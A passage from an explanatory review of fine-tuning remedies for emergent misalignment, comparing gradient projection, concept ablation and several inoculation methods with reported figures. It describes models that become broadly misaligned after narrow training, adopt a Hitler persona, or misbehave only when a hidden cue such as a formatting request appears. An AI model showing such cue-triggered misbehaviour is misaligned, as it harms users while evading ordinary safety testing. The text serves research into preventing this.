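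1. Fine-tune with LoRA in the ordinary way, and record the total update ΔW to each weight matrix.
2. For each update, compute the leading singular vectors u and v, the unit vectors for which uᵀΔWv is largest. The update responds most strongly to inputs along v, and writes the result along u.
3. Discard the trained adapter and start again from the pretrained model. At each step, replace the gradient g for that matrix with

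g − (uᵀgv)uvᵀ

In a 2×2 example, let u = v = (1, 0) and let the gradient be [[3, 1], [1, 2]]. Then uᵀgv is 3 and uvᵀ is [[1, 0], [0, 0]], so the new gradient is

[[3, 1], [1, 2]] − 3 × [[1, 0], [0, 0]] = [[0, 1], [1, 2]]

Only the link from the first input to the first output disappears. The model can still learn to use the first input for other outputs, or to produce the first output from other inputs. VETO, the method for video models, would remove the whole first column if (1, 0) were its only blocked direction. GRASP also leaves the pretrained weights unchanged, since the model may already use the same direction for legitimate purposes. It aims to keep fine-tuning from adding new reliance on that direction.

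The method assumes that the leading direction is the spurious one. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues prove that this is approximately true under three assumptions about the gradient of each example, which they divide into a spurious part and a task part:

- **Coherence:** the spurious part always points in the same direction and varies only in strength.
- **Task complexity:** the average task part μ is spread over r directions of similar size, because the task has many subtypes. Insecure code, for instance, includes both database attacks and hard-coded passwords.
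- **Surprise:** the average strength α of the spurious part is much greater than the size of μ, because the pretrained model didn't expect the persona to accompany the task.

If u_S and v_S are the true spurious directions and N is the number of examples, then

|u·u_S| × |v·v_S| ≥ 1 − 2‖μ‖/(α√r) − O(τ/(α√N))

where τ measures how much the task part varies between examples. A value of 1 would mean perfect identification. If the spurious part is five times as strong as the task part and the task has 25 directions, the middle term is 0.08, so the overlap is at least 0.92 apart from noise. With a single task direction, the guarantee falls to 0.6. More data shrinks only the noise term. A second theorem states that under these assumptions GRASP removes nearly all of the spurious part and at most a fraction of the task part that shrinks in proportion to 1/√r.

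The third assumption excludes many of the correlations that affect ordinary fine-tuning. A malicious persona would be unlikely under a model that has had safety training, but formal wording in coding requests probably wouldn't be. In that case the leading direction might belong to the task, and GRASP would hinder learning it. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee is empty when the assumption fails, and suggest inspecting the leading vectors before deciding whether to remove them, so the method still requires someone's judgment even though it needs no labels.

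### Comparison with concept ablation

Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Helena Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, works on activations instead of gradients. Someone first identifies directions in the model's activations that represent the unwanted concept. During fine-tuning, the method then removes the component of each activation h along such a direction d:

h − (h·d)d

With d = (1, 0), the activation (3, 1) becomes (0, 1). The model has to learn the task without using the concept, so strengthening the concept would do little to reduce the training loss. One version finds the directions with principal component analysis (PCA), which identifies the main ways activations vary. Another uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that separates activations into more interpretable features.

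Gilligan-Lee and colleagues compared the methods on a 32-billion-parameter coding model trained on insecure code. Misalignment is the share of misaligned answers among the coherent answers to general questions. The task score is the share of coding answers that contain a vulnerability, so a higher score means the model learned more of what the data was meant to teach.

| Training | Misaligned answers | Task score |
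|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| CAFT with PCA | 0.5% | 84.8% |
| CAFT with a sparse autoencoder | 2.4% | 87.3% |
| Gradient projection with a labelled direction, 2 passes | 3.3% | 93.6% |
| GRASP, 3 passes | 0.0% | 92.3% |

The fourth method blocked a direction that the researchers had found from answers labelled as aligned or misaligned. After one pass through the data, only 0.6% of the model's answers were misaligned, but the rate rose in the second pass. The researchers attribute this rise to the model encoding the persona in other ways. GRASP's rate stayed at zero. The CAFT figures appear to come from the original publication, so differences in training may explain part of GRASP's advantage.

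In a 1.5-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on bad medical advice, GRASP reduced misalignment from 2.7% to 0.5%, a difference of fewer than 20 answers out of 800. Removing the corresponding direction from the activations during training reduced it to 1.3%. The model trained with GRASP still reproduced the subtly bad medical advice as closely as the ordinary one did, which counted as success because giving that advice was the task.

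The third test used financial advice from Reddit, with right-leaning posts making up 70% of the training set. A judge scored the model's answers on unrelated political topics from 0 (left) to 1 (right). The average was 0.336 before fine-tuning, 0.473 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.397 with GRASP. Both kinds of fine-tuning lowered the score for the substance of the financial advice, from 1.69 out of 5 to 0.77 with ordinary fine-tuning and 0.99 with GRASP.

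Better data selection might have solved this problem more simply. The researchers labelled 16,358 posts by political lean, then created the skew by choosing all 2,385 right-leaning posts and only 1,022 neutral ones. A developer with the same labels could choose a balanced set, but the comparison doesn't include one.

Nadaf's experiments give mixed support to the idea of restricting gradients. Removing the reckless-speaker directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut misalignment from 27.7% to zero, but it also cut the model's score on the narrow task from 0.902 to zero. This supports Gilligan-Lee and colleagues' concern that removing a concept entirely is too drastic. Removing the same directions from the gradient barely changed misalignment, which was 26.6% compared with 26.7% without the removal. These directions came from activations, whereas GRASP's come from the weight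 update. In a test closer to GRASP, Nadaf blocked eight directions derived from the weight updates of other misaligned models, and misalignment fell only from 22.6% to 20.9%. GRASP may work better because it takes its directions from a first run on the same data.

### Requesting the unwanted behaviour in training

In inoculation prompting, the developer adds an instruction requesting the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts, then leaves it out when people use the model. The responses and the training algorithm stay the same. Tan and colleagues demonstrated this by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in capitalised Spanish. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model used both capitals and Spanish on other subjects. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the fine-tuned model answered in English once that instruction was removed, though it still often used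 capitals.

The same approach, using the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant", nearly eliminated emergent misalignment from three datasets, including insecure code and the odd tastes. The models still learned the narrow behaviour. For insecure code, a longer instruction describing a coding assistant whose code often has a subtle error also worked. A very similar instruction that didn't mention errors failed, so the use of different prompts in training and testing can't alone explain the result.

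If the instruction already makes Spanish words likely, their probabilities are close to the target, so the loss is small and training changes the model little. Tan and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the teaching-purpose control, where the user's request makes the insecure code unsurprising.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, a separate paper with the same main title, turn this into an approximate formula:

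change in the trait without the instruction = k(T* − Tₛ)

T* is the level of the trait in the training responses, and Tₛ is the level the original model shows when given the instruction. k measures how well learning carries over to prompts without the instruction. If 90% of the training responses show the trait, the instruction elicits it 80% of the time, and k is 1, training adds 10 percentage points. With an irrelevant instruction that elicits the trait 5% of the time, training would add 85 points.

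The formula also predicts that an instruction that elicits a wanted trait along with the unwanted one will suppress both. When Wichers and colleagues inoculated a model against playfulness, it also failed to learn empathy from the same responses, probably because playful answers tend to be empathetic.

Wichers and colleagues also tested an ordinary spurious correlation. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on restaurant reviews in which ambiance was linked to positive sentiment, a correlation that Africa and Mani later planted too, and tested it on reviews with the opposite pattern. Telling the model during training that reviews in the ambiance category have higher sentiment recovered most of the accuracy lost to the correlation. Instructions that named food or shoe size instead worked much less well. The more an instruction made the original model follow the shortcut, the better it worked as inoculation,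 with a correlation of 0.90 across the instructions tested.

They also used the maths dataset in which users' solutions are always correct. Telling the model to "behave as if the above solution is correct" made it less likely to accept wrong solutions later. Replacing "behave" with "respond" made the instruction much less effective. In two other settings, preliminary results suggested that longer training weakened the protection.

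### Misbehaviour that returns with a cue

Inoculation puts a reason for the behaviour in the prompt, so the model can learn to misbehave whenever the prompt has that feature. Dubiński and colleagues found that this happens, and that two other common remedies have a similar weakness. They call the result conditional misalignment. The table compares results on ordinary questions with results on questions that contained a cue from the training data.

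| Training | Model | Ordinary questions | Cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% harmless recipes | GPT-4o | 0% | A question about boredom on a fishing trip | 8.7% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | A request to format the answer as a Python string | 22.3% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | GPT-4o | Near 0% | The same formatting request | 0.41% |
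| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | Near 0% | A teaching purpose | 7.1% |

The mixtures are the most worrying cases because developers routinely combine data from many sources. They also resemble the experiment with number lists, where clean examples turned a user's name into a trigger. When insecure code made up 90% of the mixture, GPT-4o still looked safe on ordinary questions, but it gave misaligned answers 25.0% of the time when the prompt included the formatting request.

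The evidence is weaker for the other two remedies. Later training on harmless chats left very little misbehaviour even with the cue, and GPT-4o trained on the teaching version gave misaligned answers only 0.3% of the time when the question mentioned teaching. Dubiński and colleagues also note that the remedies often reduced misbehaviour with the cue as well as without it. A developer who tests only ordinary questions may wrongly think the problem has gone.

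Inoculation left some less predictable triggers. GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code with the malicious-assistant instruction also gave misaligned answers after harmless system prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", while the original model and models trained on secure code didn't. In another experiment, the training data included 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, and the inoculation instruction was to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Without a system prompt, most of the inoculated models rarely or never identified as Hitler. With the inoculation instruction, they did so nearly 100% of the time, compared with 31% for models trained without inoculation. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" could trigger the persona. A differently worded inoculation instruction left only triggers that closely resembled it, so the problem depends heavily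 on the wording.

Wichers and colleagues saw a milder version with the restaurant reviews. When they repeated the inoculation instruction at test time, the inoculated model relied on ambiance more than the ordinary one did. Inoculation aims only to stop a behaviour from appearing by default, whereas machine unlearning aims to remove it from the model.

### Attempts to remove the remaining triggers

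Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic had reported that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in reinforcement learning on production tasks. Dubiński and colleagues offer several reasons why their results look worse. Anthropic tested its models without the inoculation instruction and trained them on their own responses, which included reasoning.

They tested the last two differences with supervised fine-tuning on deliberately wrong trivia answers. When GPT-4.1 was trained on its own answers, repeating the inoculation instruction produced misaligned responses 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's answers. Similar instructions with an opposite or harmless meaning no longer had any effect. Training DeepSeek-V3.1 on another model's answers with their reasoning lowered the rate to 3.1%, from 18.4% in an earlier experiment. But training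 on answers from the same source without the reasoning gave 6.3%, so the reasoning accounts for only part of the drop. Training on a model's own answers helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B, so neither change is a reliable fix.

In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) replaced the instruction with a LoRA adapter. They trained this adapter on separate examples of the unwanted behaviour, froze it and left it attached while a second adapter learned the task, then discarded the first. Because the first adapter already supplies the unwanted behaviour, training puts less pressure on the second to learn it. The basic version left fewer and much weaker unexpected triggers than inoculation prompting did.

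An adapter can also represent a trait that no instruction would elicit. In one test, the training responses were in French written in a cipher that the model didn't know. Inoculation prompting couldn't stop the model from learning the cipher, but with an inoculation adapter the model learned French without reliably learning the cipher. Across nine such tests, the adapters gave a better average trade-off between wanted and unwanted traits than inoculation prompting or CAFT, though the uncertainty was large. Versions that preserved more of the wanted trait generally left more triggers.

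Dymkiewicz and colleagues instead added a little data curation, in a method called stratified inoculation prompting. It needs a small set of examples that show the wanted behaviour without the unwanted one, which made up 5% of the data in their main tests. The method repeats these examples until they fill 25% of the training positions and pairs them with varied prompts that don't request the unwanted behaviour. All other examples receive the inoculation instruction. The contrast ties the unwanted behaviour more closely to that instruction, which ordinary users are unlikely to send.

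In all six of their tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour under other prompts more than ordinary inoculation did, and on average it preserved more of the wanted behaviour. Repeating the 5% worked about as well as using 25% or 50% distinct clean examples. Including bad examples in the clean set substantially increased the unwanted behaviour, while leaving good examples in the rest of the data did little harm. A developer should therefore prefer a small, reliable clean set to a larger one that may contain bad examples.

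Inoculating earlier in training doesn't avoid the problem. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tried it in mid-training, using an invented token instead of an ordinary description. Misalignment was 0.21 under the default prompt and 0.51 when the prompt mentioned quarantine. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) describes a further training stage in which the inoculation instruction is put back and the model learns to respond as it would without that instruction.

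*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that the prompts most likely to bring back the behaviour produced internal activations similar to those produced by the inoculation instruction. Similarity between activations predicted a trigger's strength better than similarity between the texts did. Comparing activations could help developers who can't remove every trigger search for them more efficiently, including dangerous prompts that look harmless.

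### What each remedy requires in advance

The remedies differ in how much a developer must already know about the unwanted behaviour.

| Remedy | What the developer needs |
|---|---|
| GRASP | Reason to believe that the strongest direction in the update is the unwanted one |
| CAFT | The internal directions that represent the unwanted concept |
| Inoculation prompting | An instruction that makes the original model show the behaviour |
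| Inoculation adapters | Separate examples of the behaviour |
| Stratified inoculation | An effective instruction and a few reliably clean examples |
| Filtering | A way to recognise the bad examples, and enough good ones left over |
| Counterexamples | The misleading cue, and correct responses for prompts where it misleads |

Filtering the insecure-code dataset would leave nothing, because every response is bad. Group reweighting doesn't work either, because no group of examples lacks the persona. Rewriting the responses as secure code prevents the misalignment, and would usually be the right solution for a real developer. The training-side remedies are more useful when a response is worth keeping despite a fault. Dymkiewicz and colleagues give the example of well-documented code that contains a vulnerability.

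GRASP is the only method in the table that might remove a correlation nobody has thought of, but its theory requires the correlation to dominate the update. Tülu 3's link between formal wording and code may be too weak for that. Counterexamples don't have this limitation, because even a weak shortcut gives the wrong answer on a casual request for code. But somebody has to suspect that wording matters before they can write a counterexample.
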